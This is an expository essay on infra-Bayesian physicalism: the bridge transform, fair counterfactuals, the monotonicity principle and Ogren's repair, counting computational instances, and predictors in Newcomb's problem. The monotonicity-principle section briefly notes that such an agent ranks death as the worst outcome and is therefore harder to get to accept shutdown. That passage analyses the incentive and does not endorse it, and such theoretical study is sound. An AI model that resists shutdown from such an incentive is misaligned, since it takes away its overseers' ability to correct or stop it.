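The agent chooses among policies, where a policy π is a table that gives an action for every history. The transform produces a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), where y is a computational universe and α is the set of universes that the physical state does not rule out. For each policy, the agent keeps the contributions that put weight only on pairs compatible with π and finds the highest expected loss among them. It then follows the policy with the lowest such loss.

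The obvious test of compatibility is whether y gives G(h) = π(h) for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual. It makes the agent responsible for everything any copy of its code does, including copies that someone has started with false memories.

The following example shows why that is a problem. There are two equally likely worlds, one where lever A is safe and one where lever B is safe. Pulling the unsafe lever loses 10 units. On Monday the agent runs a test, reads on a display which lever is safe, and decides whether to write the result down. On Tuesday it pulls a lever. In each world, someone also starts a second copy of the agent's code on Tuesday, with a detailed memory of a Monday on which the display showed the wrong lever. This copy also pulls a lever, and pulling the unsafe one again loses 10 units.

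| Policy for Tuesday | Expected loss, naive | Expected loss, fair |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever that the display showed | 10 | 10 |
| Always pull A | 10 | 15 |
| Pull the other lever | 10 | 20 |

Under the naive counterfactual, the deluded copy loses whatever the real agent gains by trusting its memory. Every policy loses 10 units, so the test is useless. An agent that reasons this way can't learn from experience if it thinks such copies are common.

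The fair counterfactual requires G(h) = π(h) only for histories that the world has instantiated. A history h counts as instantiated, given y and α, if it meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier point in h, all the universes in α agree that G would have taken the action that h records there.
2. The answers that the agent's computer gives in h are correct according to y.

In the world where A is safe, nobody ran the agent's code on Monday with B on the display, so the physical state does not determine what the agent would have done at that point, and the deluded copy's history fails the first condition. The policy no longer applies to this copy. The agent therefore treats the copy's choice as an outside event and assumes the worst about it, which adds 10 units to the loss of every policy. Trusting its memory is now the best policy.

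The first condition also excludes a copy that remembers doing something the agent would never do. The second condition matters because Kosoy and Appel give the agent a computer for running experiments, and the agent can learn from them only if it can assume that the computer works. When Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the chain, Kosoy answered that they would not, because the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

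The fair counterfactual still counts some deceived copies. If someone shows a copy a false display on Monday, only the latest observation is false, and the agent did take all the earlier actions. That history is instantiated, and the policy applies to it. This seems right, since the agent does see the false display.

Kosoy and Appel called the definition tentative in 2021. Their only result supporting it was that the verdict on a policy doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes for impossible histories, in which the agent remembers an action the policy would not have taken.

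### An ordinary agent in an ordinary environment

The theory should agree with the standard one when the agent's location is not in doubt. To check this, Kosoy and Appel start from a selfish agent whose ordinary loss function gives a number for each complete history, from the beginning of the agent's life to the end. They turn this into a loss that depends on y and α as follows. They call a history experienced if it is instantiated and the physical state fixes the action the agent takes at the end of it. For each experienced history, they find the largest loss among the complete histories that extend it. The agent's loss is the smallest of these numbers.

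For a single agent that lives to the end, this is the ordinary loss. If the agent dies early, it is the highest loss the agent could have ended up with had it survived.

Suppose a fair coin decides the colour of the room, and the losses are as follows:

| Room | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 4 | 2 |

The standard theory gives the policy "left in red, right in green" an expected loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. In the physicalist calculation, the physical state is what happened, for example that the room was red and the left hand went up. That state is consistent with every policy that raises the left hand in a red room, so it realizes G(red) but not G(green). The agent then experiences only the red room, and its loss is 1. If the coin makes the room green, the state realizes G(green) and the loss is 2. The expected loss is again 1.5.

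Kosoy and Appel prove that the two calculations agree if two conditions hold. The environment must be causal, meaning each observation depends only on what has happened so far and not on what the agent would have done in other situations. The observations the agent gets from its computer must also be consistent with its policy. In this theorem, Γ contains only the agent's own responses. A second theorem adds other programs, provided the agent's beliefs about them don't depend on which policy it follows.

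Together, the conditions imply that the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself in a situation without experiencing that situation. On the physicalist account, an agent that is in the red room and simulates itself in the green one has experienced both. The standard theory counts only the red room as experienced. The two theories also differ on a selfish agent whose environment contains a predictor that simulates it.

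The theorem shows that, in the simplest case, the transform finds every instance of the agent and no false ones. It gives little indication of whether an agent could locate itself in a world of particles or cells, because the physical states in the theorem are already lists of the agent's actions and observations.

### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy uses the two rooms to explain the strangest feature of the theory. Suppose the agent has no memory and cares only about two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. If we ignore cases in which the world fixes only a relation between the two programs, it may realize both programs, only G(red), only G(green), or neither. The theory requires the losses to satisfy

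L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

Under the monotonicity principle, the agent can never be worse off because the world runs more programs. This follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. The agent judges by the worst case, so if it would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does.

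A designer could still write down a loss function that breaks the inequalities, but the agent would not act on it. Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing the loss of each set α by the highest loss among α and all its subsets, which realize at least as much, makes no difference to any expected loss. Suppose the red room is a torture chamber, the green room is pleasant, and not existing is somewhere in between:

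| Realized programs | Loss as written | Loss that guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The agent considers non-existence as bad as torture, because it can never rule out that the red room is running at some finer level of the world. For the same reason, it does not prefer the green room alone to both rooms.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and an additional copy never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable that world is. Most people can imagine lives worse than death and worlds it would be better not to create.

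Avoiding the principle by letting the agent care about physical states directly would bring back bridge rules, along with the problems that the theory was meant to remove. Each hypothesis has its own physical vocabulary, so the designer would have to say what counts as suffering in terms of particles, in terms of cells, and so on.

Kosoy and Appel considered four responses in 2021. The one they found most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but human beings are not perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary reason for them to be. Another was that something is wrong with the formalism. A third was that death is never certain. An agent that always gives some probability to an afterlife will rank apparent death above the worst case, so a preference for death over torture might reflect an unusual prior rather than an unusual loss. The last was to accept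 the consequences.

They also suggested that the principle might do little damage. An AI that had learned a person's preferences but obeyed the principle would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. This makes the principle somewhat less worrying in practice, but it doesn't make it a plausible account of what anyone values.

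### A transform that can rule programs out

Ogren published a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The repair first defines which beliefs about y and α are acceptable, without mentioning physical states. A computationalist hypothesis is a convex, closed and downward closed set of contributions over pairs (y, α) that meets simpler forms of the bridge transform's two conditions. First, its contributions give weight only to pairs in which y is in α. Second, reshuffling any of its contributions gives a result that is also in the set. The second condition leads to Ogren's rule that an agent can't be certain of an output that nothing in the world computes.

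Such a set, unlike the original bridge transform, doesn't have to contain the contributions obtained by moving weight to a smaller α. A computationalist hypothesis can therefore imply that the world doesn't run a given program, and the monotonicity principle no longer holds. The agent from the last example could act on its losses as written, and might prefer not existing to being in the red room.

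Ogren shows that mixing two computationalist hypotheses or taking their overlap gives another computationalist hypothesis. Ogren also shows that if one program's output determines whether the world runs another program, the hypothesis must realize the first program at least in part. For example, if the agent enters the red room only when some program returns 0, the world can't determine whether G(red) runs without determining something about that program.

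A new version of the transform, which Ogren calls conservative, derives such hypotheses from beliefs about physics. Starting from a physicalist hypothesis, it works as follows:

1. Apply the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, meaning those to which we can't add weight, and in which we can't move any weight to a larger α, without leaving the set.
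3. Add everything that we get from these by reshuffling.
4. Add all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

The second step ensures, as Kosoy puts it informally, that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. Every computationalist hypothesis is the result of applying this transform to some physicalist hypothesis, so the transform excludes no acceptable hypothesis.

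Under the liberal transform, the rock in the morning sun might still run the agent's code at some finer level. Under the conservative transform, the rock doesn't run the code if the agent is completely ignorant of what its code will return and the rock behaves the same way in every case, because the maximal contributions then put all their weight on the largest α.

### The price of the repair

Kosoy and Appel had mentioned in 2021 that keeping only the maximal elements would be a cheap way to escape the monotonicity principle. They were reluctant to do so because they expected it to destroy refinement, the property that a more specific belief always leads to a more specific verdict. Ogren confirms that the conservative transform lacks this property. The counterexample is a program with two outputs in the world with a single physical state, like the rock that never changes:

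| What the agent believes about the output | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | The program may or may not run | The program certainly doesn't run |
| The output is 0 | The program certainly runs | The program certainly runs |

The belief in the second row is a special case of the belief in the first, because complete ignorance includes the possibility that the output is 0. Under the liberal transform, the verdict in the second row is also a special case of the verdict in the first. Under the conservative transform, the two verdicts contradict each other. An agent using it that starts out ignorant and then learns the output would go from certain that the program doesn't run to certain that it does, even though its beliefs about the physical world haven't changed.

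A more detailed description of the world can reverse the verdict in the same way. Suppose the device that stores the program's output in a register has a lamp that doesn't depend on the output. While the agent's set of physical states leaves out the register, the conservative verdict is that the program doesn't run, but once the agent includes the register, the verdict is that it certainly does.

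The reversal is easier to accept if we treat the first verdict as a default that the agent may have to withdraw, but then the agent should not rely heavily on it. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle captures something true about learning, since an agent can become confident that a program is running but not that it isn't. A loss function that heavily penalizes certain computations would therefore depend on the judgment that they aren't running, which is the part of the verdict that evidence supports least.

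Neither transform has every desirable property, since the liberal one can't rule anything out and the conservative one lacks refinement. Finding a set of properties that singles out one transform is still an open task. Ogren hopes the search will either confirm an existing definition or lead to a better one.

### Learning

The other gap concerns learning, which the fair counterfactual was supposed to make possible. Learning theorists measure success by regret, the difference between the loss an agent incurs and the loss it would have incurred had it known the right hypothesis from the start. A regret bound guarantees that this difference stays small. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that no one had yet proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, but that simple ones should be within reach. For example, if an agent can learn which universe it is in from an experiment that adds nothing to its loss,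 it should do as well as if it had known all along. Three years later, Ogren still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework, and wrote that researchers had yet to define regret for physicalist agents.

Kosoy has since sketched a definition. In general, an agent can't be sure of learning about the physical universe by experiment, because some experiments are mistakes it can't undo. It can learn mathematics by running programs, as long as it may ignore their side effects. In the sketch, a learning program first experiments on a simulator, with no information from outside, and then writes the program that will control the agent's actions. Its regret should shrink as the agent gets more computing power.

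Ignoring side effects is a large concession for an agent that cares about which computations the world runs. If it tests a plan by simulating the affected people in full detail, those people's experiences occur in the simulation.

No regret bound for physicalist agents appears to have come out in 2026, though work on infra-Bayesian learning has continued. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options. The true hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each option, and an adversary chooses from that set in every round. For one linear version, they found an efficient algorithm whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm. *Infra-Bayesian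 Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones. The bandit problem specifies the learner's options and observations from the start, so the learner never has to work out where in the world it is.

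## A computer split in two: counting copies and degrees

A computer made of copper wires runs the agent's code. Someone cuts every wire, gate and memory cell lengthwise until there are two thinner computers going through the same states at the same time. The agent had one instance at the beginning and seems to have two at the end. Bostrom (2006) uses this case in *Quantity of experience* to ask when the number changes.

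The cut has four steps:

1. Signals run along the wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane along the wire's axis, which no current crosses.
3. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane.
4. Someone cuts through the sheet and moves the halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each half carries the original current and voltage.

Bostrom concludes that one computer becomes two at step 3, when the sheet goes in. Imagining a plane does nothing to the wire, and moving the halves apart doesn't change how they work, because they are already independent. The sheet blocks no current, since none was crossing the plane. But before step 3, current would have flowed around an obstruction in the upper half of the wire through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could compute something different if given different inputs. Bostrom notes that Klein's dispositional account gives the same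 answer. A criterion based only on what actually happens cannot explain why the sheet matters.

### Do identical copies count separately?

Bostrom assumes that running a suitable program produces experiences, and asks whether two identical runs produce two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or one, which he calls Unification. The only defender of Unification he found is Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until each brain consists of the other's matter. You never move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this argument is about who the person is, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

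Unification would also mean that copying a brain in pain adds no pain. If the universe is infinite, random processes produce every possible brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause pain.

Bostrom's other argument matters more to the agent because it concerns learning. Suppose astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and read 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky astronomers read 3.1 even if 2.7 is correct. If copies count separately, far more astronomers read 2.7 than 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, each exact experience exists only once, and there are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7. The astronomers then learn nothing from the reading, just as an agent that finds itself in every rock learns nothing from the lamp. This is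 a strong reason to give more weight to observations that occur more often, though it doesn't show that every copy must count as exactly one.

### Fractions of an instance

Step 3 can happen gradually. We could duplicate one gate at a time and let the two outputs rejoin before the next gate. This doesn't create a second mind, since a single gate is too simple to have experiences. But if we make the parallel stretches longer, one will eventually be large enough to produce an experience by itself. Part of the agent's run then exists twice and the rest once, so every part still has a whole number of copies.

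We could also insert a sheet everywhere at once but make it leaky, letting a signal through with probability P at any moment. If P is large, the halves usually stay linked, but there is a tiny chance that nothing leaks during an entire run. In that case, it is unclear whether one computation took place or two.

Bostrom shows that the same problem arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose that every gate happens to give the right output during a run. There are three possibilities:

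- Each gate is reliable unless a hidden chance device disables it, and no device did so. On Klein's account, the computer ran the program.
- Some devices did disable their gates, but the random outputs happened to be correct. The computer only mimicked the program.
- There are no hidden devices. Each gate simply has a 99% tendency to give the right output.

In the last case, we can imagine a series of computers whose gates range from perfectly reliable to purely random. The perfect computer runs the program and the random one doesn't, but Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability could decide whether the program runs. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the gates become less reliable, so a computer might produce 0.85 minds. A partly separated pair of computers could produce between 1 and 2 minds.

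The experience would feel the same. Bostrom says that if the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers it instead of two. This gives him a reply to Chalmers's fading qualia argument, since the person who receives the chips might lose quantity of experience without noticing.

Bostrom doesn't derive a formula for the quantity, but a probability may serve the same purpose. A gate that is right 99% of the time behaves exactly like one that works perfectly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If such a gate gives the right output, the probability that it was working is 0.98/0.99. If 16 such gates all give the right output, the probability that all of them were working is (0.98/0.99)¹⁶, or about 0.85. An agent could read this as an 85% chance that the program ran once, whereas on Bostrom's reading 0.85 of an instance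 certainly ran. The two readings differ only if the gates contain no hidden devices, and their outputs can't reveal whether they do.

### Counting independent implementations

Jacques Mallah, a medical physicist, has tried to count instances directly. His *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* begins with the flaw that Chalmers left in his own criterion, which accepts the exploding system whose parts all record one another. An ordinary weighing scale exposes the same flaw. If each of several objects is twice as heavy as the one before, the pointer's position shows which of them are on the scale. If we read the objects as the digits of a binary number, and label each pointer position by whether that number is prime, the scale tests for primes. The digits occupy separate places and the labels are right for every combination, so Chalmers's conditions hold. We may even let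 a missing object stand for 1 in some places, so that an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

Mallah's remedy limits the information behind each label. The physical variables that determine one part's value must not reveal:

- the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the value itself reveals;
- the present values of the other parts.

The pointer reveals every digit, so the scale doesn't test for primes. The exploding system fails for the same reason, and so would a world program that makes every part of a world copy every other part. Real devices always retain some trace of their inputs, so Mallah lets the mapping group nearby physical values into ranges and applies the test to those ranges. This approach requires each physical system to have one privileged description, because relabelling its variables could change what they reveal.

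We can't find the number of instances of a computation simply by counting mappings. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, describes a computer whose switches can take any whole value from −n to +n, all currently set to +s or −s. A mapping may recognize only certain sizes, say 1, 3 and 6, as long as s is among them. If n is 10, there are 2⁹ = 512 such sets of sizes, and each gives a valid mapping. Counting each mapping as an instance would therefore make a brain with larger switches count as hundreds of people, which is absurd.

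Mallah considers several rules for which mappings to count. The one that best fits the split computer treats mappings as independent only if we could start each instance in any state, whatever states the others were in. The number of instances is the size of the largest independent set of mappings. All 512 mappings depend on the same switches, so they count once. In a single wire, the upper and lower halves can't carry different signals, so the uncut computer is one instance. Once the sheet is in place, the halves can carry different signals, so there are two instances.

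This agrees with Bostrom about step 3 but does not allow fractions. Mallah requires the transitions to hold without exception, so a computer with intrinsically random gates would not run the program even if its errors were extremely rare. If a system repeats the same short computation, Mallah is unsure whether to count it once, because nothing new gets worked out, or once for each repetition.

### A thick computer weighs more

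Under UDASSA, an instance has more weight if it is easier to extract from the world. Christiano considered a computer two atoms thick in *The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption* (April 2011), one of the posts collected on LessWrong's *UDASSA* page. Suppose that a program which reads the agent's state from one layer of atoms takes 1,000 bits. There are two such programs for the thick computer, one for each layer, so its weight is

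2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

If the layers separate, each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the total is unchanged, so nothing has to happen at step 3. Christiano accepts that the thick computer counts for twice as much as a thin one, since otherwise we would have to say exactly when splitting creates the extra value. We would have to do so even for two computers that touch without exchanging signals, or that occasionally compare their states and destroy themselves if they differ.

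Oddly, this implies that if the agent knows it is running on one of two computers, and one has wires a million times thicker than the other's, it should bet at odds of a million to one that it is on the one with thicker wires.

But an extraction program need not contain the coordinates of an atom. It could find the computer as a whole and follow it through time, and the instructions for that are about as long for thick wires as for thin ones. After a split, the program needs one more bit to say which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight. The two kinds of program give different results if the thick computer simply loses a layer:

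| | Independent instances | Weight using coordinates | Weight using tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick computer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two halves, moved apart | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Thick computer that has lost one layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true weight is a sum over both kinds of program, and the shorter kind dominates. Nobody knows which kind is shorter, and the answer may depend on the choice of universal computer.

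*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* offers a simpler explanation of why the number of computers seems to matter. Suppose a fair coin decides whether there is one computer (heads) or two separate ones (tails). Each computer can accept a bet that wins one unit on tails and loses c on heads. Both computers win on tails, so accepting is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × c on average. The agent should therefore accept if c is less than 2, as though tails had probability 2/3. If tails instead produces a single computer with double-thick transistors, there is only one bet, and the agent should accept only if c is less than 1. The same signals pass through the same transistors in both cases, and only the number of bets differs. Counting bets shows the agent how to bet without deciding how many instances there are, but it doesn't help an agent that cares about the instances themselves, for example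 because they are in pain.

### A set has no room for a number

The bridge transform gives the same result at all four steps. It returns α, the set of computational universes that the physical state does not rule out. The physical state fixes the program's output whether one register in the thick computer stores it or two registers in separate computers do, so α is the same. Each list in Γ gives one output for the program, however many machines run it, so α can show that something computed the output but not how many times.

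For identical copies, this amounts to Unification. An agent whose losses depend only on computational universes and α is indifferent between one happy instance and two. It can tell copies apart only if they receive different observations. If the two halves see different serial numbers, the code's responses to them are separate programs, and α can record both.

Bostrom's argument about the astronomers therefore applies to this theory too. In an infinite universe, the physical state realizes both the agent's response to a reading of 2.7 and its response to a reading of 3.1, whichever temperature is right. Kosoy and Appel can again reply only that such a hypothesis has little influence on the agent's choices.

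The bridge transform provides a number between 0 and 1, the total variation distance that gave the lamp program a probability of at least 0.3 of being realized. It behaves differently from Bostrom's 0.85 when we add copies. Suppose two such lamps respond to the program independently. Both are dark with probability 0.49 if the output is 0 and 0.16 if it is 1. The distance is now 0.33, less than the 0.6 we would get by adding the lamps' separate distances, and it never exceeds 1 however many lamps we add. Bostrom's quantities would add up, so ten computers that each produce 0.3 of a mind would produce three minds.

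The distance concerns the probability that the world runs the program at all, whereas Bostrom's quantity is the amount of experience in a computer whose physics we know completely. We could give an agent both numbers, for example a probability of 0.33 that at least one instance exists and an expected quantity of 0.6.

### Branches of a measurement

Quantum mechanics may split the agent even if no one physically divides the computer. Suppose a quantum device lights a lamp with probability 0.9. If many-worlds quantum mechanics is right, the agent looks at the lamp in two branches, one where it is lit and one where it is dark. Each branch has an amplitude, and the Born rule gives the branch's probability as the square of the amplitude's magnitude.

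Mallah wants to derive these probabilities by counting instances. In each branch, the average positions of the particles follow nearly the same laws as in a classical computer, so each branch can run the agent's code. The parts must be independent. All these positions depend on a single wave, but Mallah allows this as long as each part depends on a different label of the wave. Similarly, the row and column of a lit square on a chessboard both depend on all 64 squares, but they are independent because shuffling the columns doesn't change the row.

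With one instance per branch, however, the agent should expect a lit lamp only half the time, which contradicts experiment. Doubling the number of instances at every split doesn't work either. People living later would then vastly outnumber people living earlier, and Mallah, writing in 2007, could hardly have expected to find himself in that year rather than in 2017.

One way to get the right ratio is to divide each branch into perpendicular components that can each support an instance. There may be infinitely many components, so we need a rule for comparing the two totals. If all components must have the same length, their number is proportional to the branch's squared amplitude, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, there could be 900 for the lit lamp and 100 for the dark one. Mallah concedes there is little independent reason to choose this rule.

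Another way to get the Born rule relies on noise from other branches. An instance that occupies a volume V of the space of possible configurations has a signal proportional to its amplitude A times V, while random noise of strength n grows only as √V. To stand out by a fixed factor, the instance needs a volume proportional to n²/A². A branch therefore has room for a number of instances proportional to A²/n², which matches the Born rule only if the noise is the same everywhere. If someone launches a rocket when the lamp lights, that branch ends up in an unusual part of the space with less noise. It would then hold more instances, so launching the rocket would make the lamp more likely to have lit. Mallah tentatively concludes that this version fails.

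In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Mallah (2009) treats it as established that the number of instances is proportional to the squared amplitude. The 2007 paper supports only the weaker conclusion that counting could lead to the Born rule under certain assumptions.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* assumes the Born rule from the start. The paper applies the bridge transform to a toy agent that has a policy and a memory tape and evolves together with its environment without collapse. A physical state lists the results of every possible measurement on the whole system, including the agent. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately, and the hypothesis does not specify how the results of different measurements are correlated.

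The paper calculates the highest probability that the agent is not instantiated with a given history, because the monotonicity principle makes the highest probability that it is instantiated always 1. We might expect the answer to be 1 − p, where p is the history's Born probability. This would be right if the physical state contained only the tape, because changing the agent's response to a history changes the tape only when that history occurs. But a measurement of the whole system can detect interference between the branches, which makes the two policies easier to tell apart. The largest total variation distance that any single measurement can produce is called the trace distance, and here it is √(2p − p²). The paper proves that the limit lies between 1 − √(2p − p²) and 1 − p:

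| Born probability p | Lowest possible limit | Highest possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

So an agent that makes a very unlikely observation may well not exist, and one that makes a very likely observation almost certainly does. The theory agrees with ordinary quantum mechanics in this sense.

It doesn't agree exactly with a single-world theory, and it doesn't always give a single observer. The paper's counterexample has two possible actions and a quantum bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The limit there is 0.13, the lowest value possible. A measurement can check whether the whole system is in the state that the agent's actual policy would produce. The probability of "yes" is 1 under that policy, ¼ if the policy differs in one branch, and 0 if it differs in both. By the same reasoning as for the lamp, the probability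 that at least one of the two observers is unrealized is at most ¼ + ¼ = ½, so both branches run the observer with a probability of at least ½. The paper suggests that exact agreement might return if the agent has many possible actions, but leaves this open.

These overlaps affect the agent's preferences. Suppose it loses one unit if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Ordinary quantum mechanics gives an expected loss of 0.5. The physicalist agent counts only the smallest loss among the histories it experiences, so it loses the unit only if the branch with 0 is not instantiated. Its expected loss is about 0.13, so it prefers this gamble to a certain loss of 0.2.

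The paper proves that if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best average loss per step approaches the ordinary one over a long run. But if a single early measurement has permanent consequences, the agent remains too optimistic by ordinary standards.

The toy model also divides the universe into agent and environment by hand, and Γ contains only the agent's policies. A more realistic version would start from a description of the universe that doesn't single out an agent, and the bridge transform would have to find the observers.

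## A predictor that forecasts the agent's choice

Some things can depend on an agent's decision before the agent has made it. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, an agent stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

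Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from the opaque box alone and $101,000 from both boxes, so it takes only the opaque box, as it would at any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal agent takes both, reasoning that its choice can't change what is in the opaque box and that taking both always yields $1,000 more.

The causal argument assumes that the predictor has already filled the box. If forecasting involves running the agent's code, the agent may be the instance that the predictor is running, in which case its choice still decides what goes into the box. So the agent needs to know whether forecasting its choice counts as running its code.

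### Does an accurate forecast need a copy?

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson argues that a good enough predictor must in effect create a copy of you. You could base your choice on the number of letters in your first-grade teacher's name, so nobody can say in advance which facts about you the predictor may leave out. Aaronson calls predicting you "you-complete", by analogy with NP-complete. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) repeats the argument and asks how you could know, while thinking about Newcomb's boxes, that you are not the simulation.

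Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out what follows for a causal agent. A person's choice may turn on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks, so Neal thinks that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% requires a simulation of the person's thoughts and of the room. If minds depend only on how their states function, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it isn't the original. Taking one box costs the original $1,000 if you are the original, and earns the original $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. At even odds, one box is better by

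½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500,

provided that the simulation cares about the original's winnings. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one box too.

One box is better whenever the agent's chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the argument doesn't need even odds, and the agent doesn't have to settle how to count instances. Nor does it have to be confident that the predictor's method runs the agent's code. If it gives that hypothesis a probability of 1 in 400, and even odds of being the simulation if the hypothesis is true, its chance of being the simulation is 1 in 800, and it should still take one box.

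The claim that accurate forecasts need a copy is weaker. The first commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* objected that it assumes prediction requires complete emulation. When a student made a similar point in the lecture, Aaronson agreed that limited data are often enough to predict well, and described a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70% of the time and surely contained no copies of the people at the keyboard. Aaronson also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Under that definition, a perfect predictor contains you however it works, so the definition can't help identify which methods run the agent.

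Neal's argument from pencils and memories concerns human beings. Neal points out that a predictor can copy a program exactly and run it on a faster computer. The predictor may also be able to forecast the program's choice without running it.

### Tables and proofs

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list of all sensible conversations of a limited length. Programmers have compiled the list in advance. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, although its replies are as good as an intelligent speaker's.

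A predictor could hold a table of the agent's choice for every history of observations. Unlike a replayed recording, the table is also right for observations that never occurred. It still fails Chalmers's criterion for automata with parts, because nothing in the table corresponds to the parts of the agent's memory acting on one another. Under the bridge transform, the table realizes the agent's response to every history it lists, as long as the entries would have been different if the code had returned something else.

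An agent that watches a lamp for 100 steps could see about 10³⁰ series of observations. If a world contains the complete table of the agent's responses to them, the table fixes all the agent's earlier responses along each series, so by Kosoy and Appel's definition the world instantiates every history the agent could reach. A hypothesis that includes such a table predicts everything the agent could see, so the agent learns no more from the lamp than it would in a world where every rock ran its code. A predictor in Newcomb's problem, however, needs only one entry from the table.

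A proof can take even less computation. Suppose the agent's code deliberates for an hour, and then its final line replaces its conclusion with "one box". A predictor that reads the final line and checks that the program always reaches it can prove what the agent will do without going through any of the states of the deliberation.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, think an agent should take one box even if the predictor doesn't run its code. The predictor needs only an accurate representation of the agent, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although no signal passes between them, because both answers depend on the same fact of arithmetic. An agent that follows functional decision theory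 considers what would happen if its decision function returned something else, and in that hypothetical it changes everything that depends on the function, including the forecast. Errors by the predictor weaken the dependence but don't remove it.

This view and Neal's differ in the case of the proof about the final line. The hour of deliberation occurs only once there, so the deliberating agent can be sure that it is the original. A causal agent would then take both boxes, whereas functional decision theory still recommends taking one.

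However, the theory relies on a criterion that it doesn't supply. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems depend on a function in the relevant sense when both compute it, but also that the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent". So their definition covers their main example only if "compute" has a looser meaning than "implement". They also leave open how an agent should work out what else would change if its function had a different output, which they regard as a technical rather than a philosophical difficulty.

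### Statistics on other agents

A predictor can also base its forecast on people who resemble the agent instead of on the agent's code. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor has, say, the library's lending records or everyone's bowling scores, and it forecasts choices with 80% accuracy. Neal thinks you should take both boxes here, because your choice and the contents of the opaque box merely have common causes.

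Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction with an example in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, but quitting protects nobody. To tell this case apart from that of a predictor, they ask which commitments a causal agent would want to make in advance. It would want to commit to taking one box before an accurate predictor examined it, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke. It would also gain nothing by committing to one box if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's bowling scores.

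Some polls fall between these cases. If the predictor polls a thousand computers that run the agent's exact code, it has run the agent a thousand times. If it polls programs that a different team wrote for the same purpose, it may have learned only what such programs usually do.

### The box under the bridge transform

The following calculation is not from Kosoy and Appel, but it uses the overlap rule that they proved for one-bit programs. Suppose the predictor fills the box and then cancels the offer, so that nobody else runs the agent and only the box could depend on its choice. The agent is completely ignorant of what its code would return. The forecast is right with probability p, which is at least ½, whichever way the agent would choose:

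| | Million in the box | Empty box |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent would take one box | p | 1 − p |
| If the agent would take both | 1 − p | p |
| Limit on "unrealized" | 1 − p | 1 − p |

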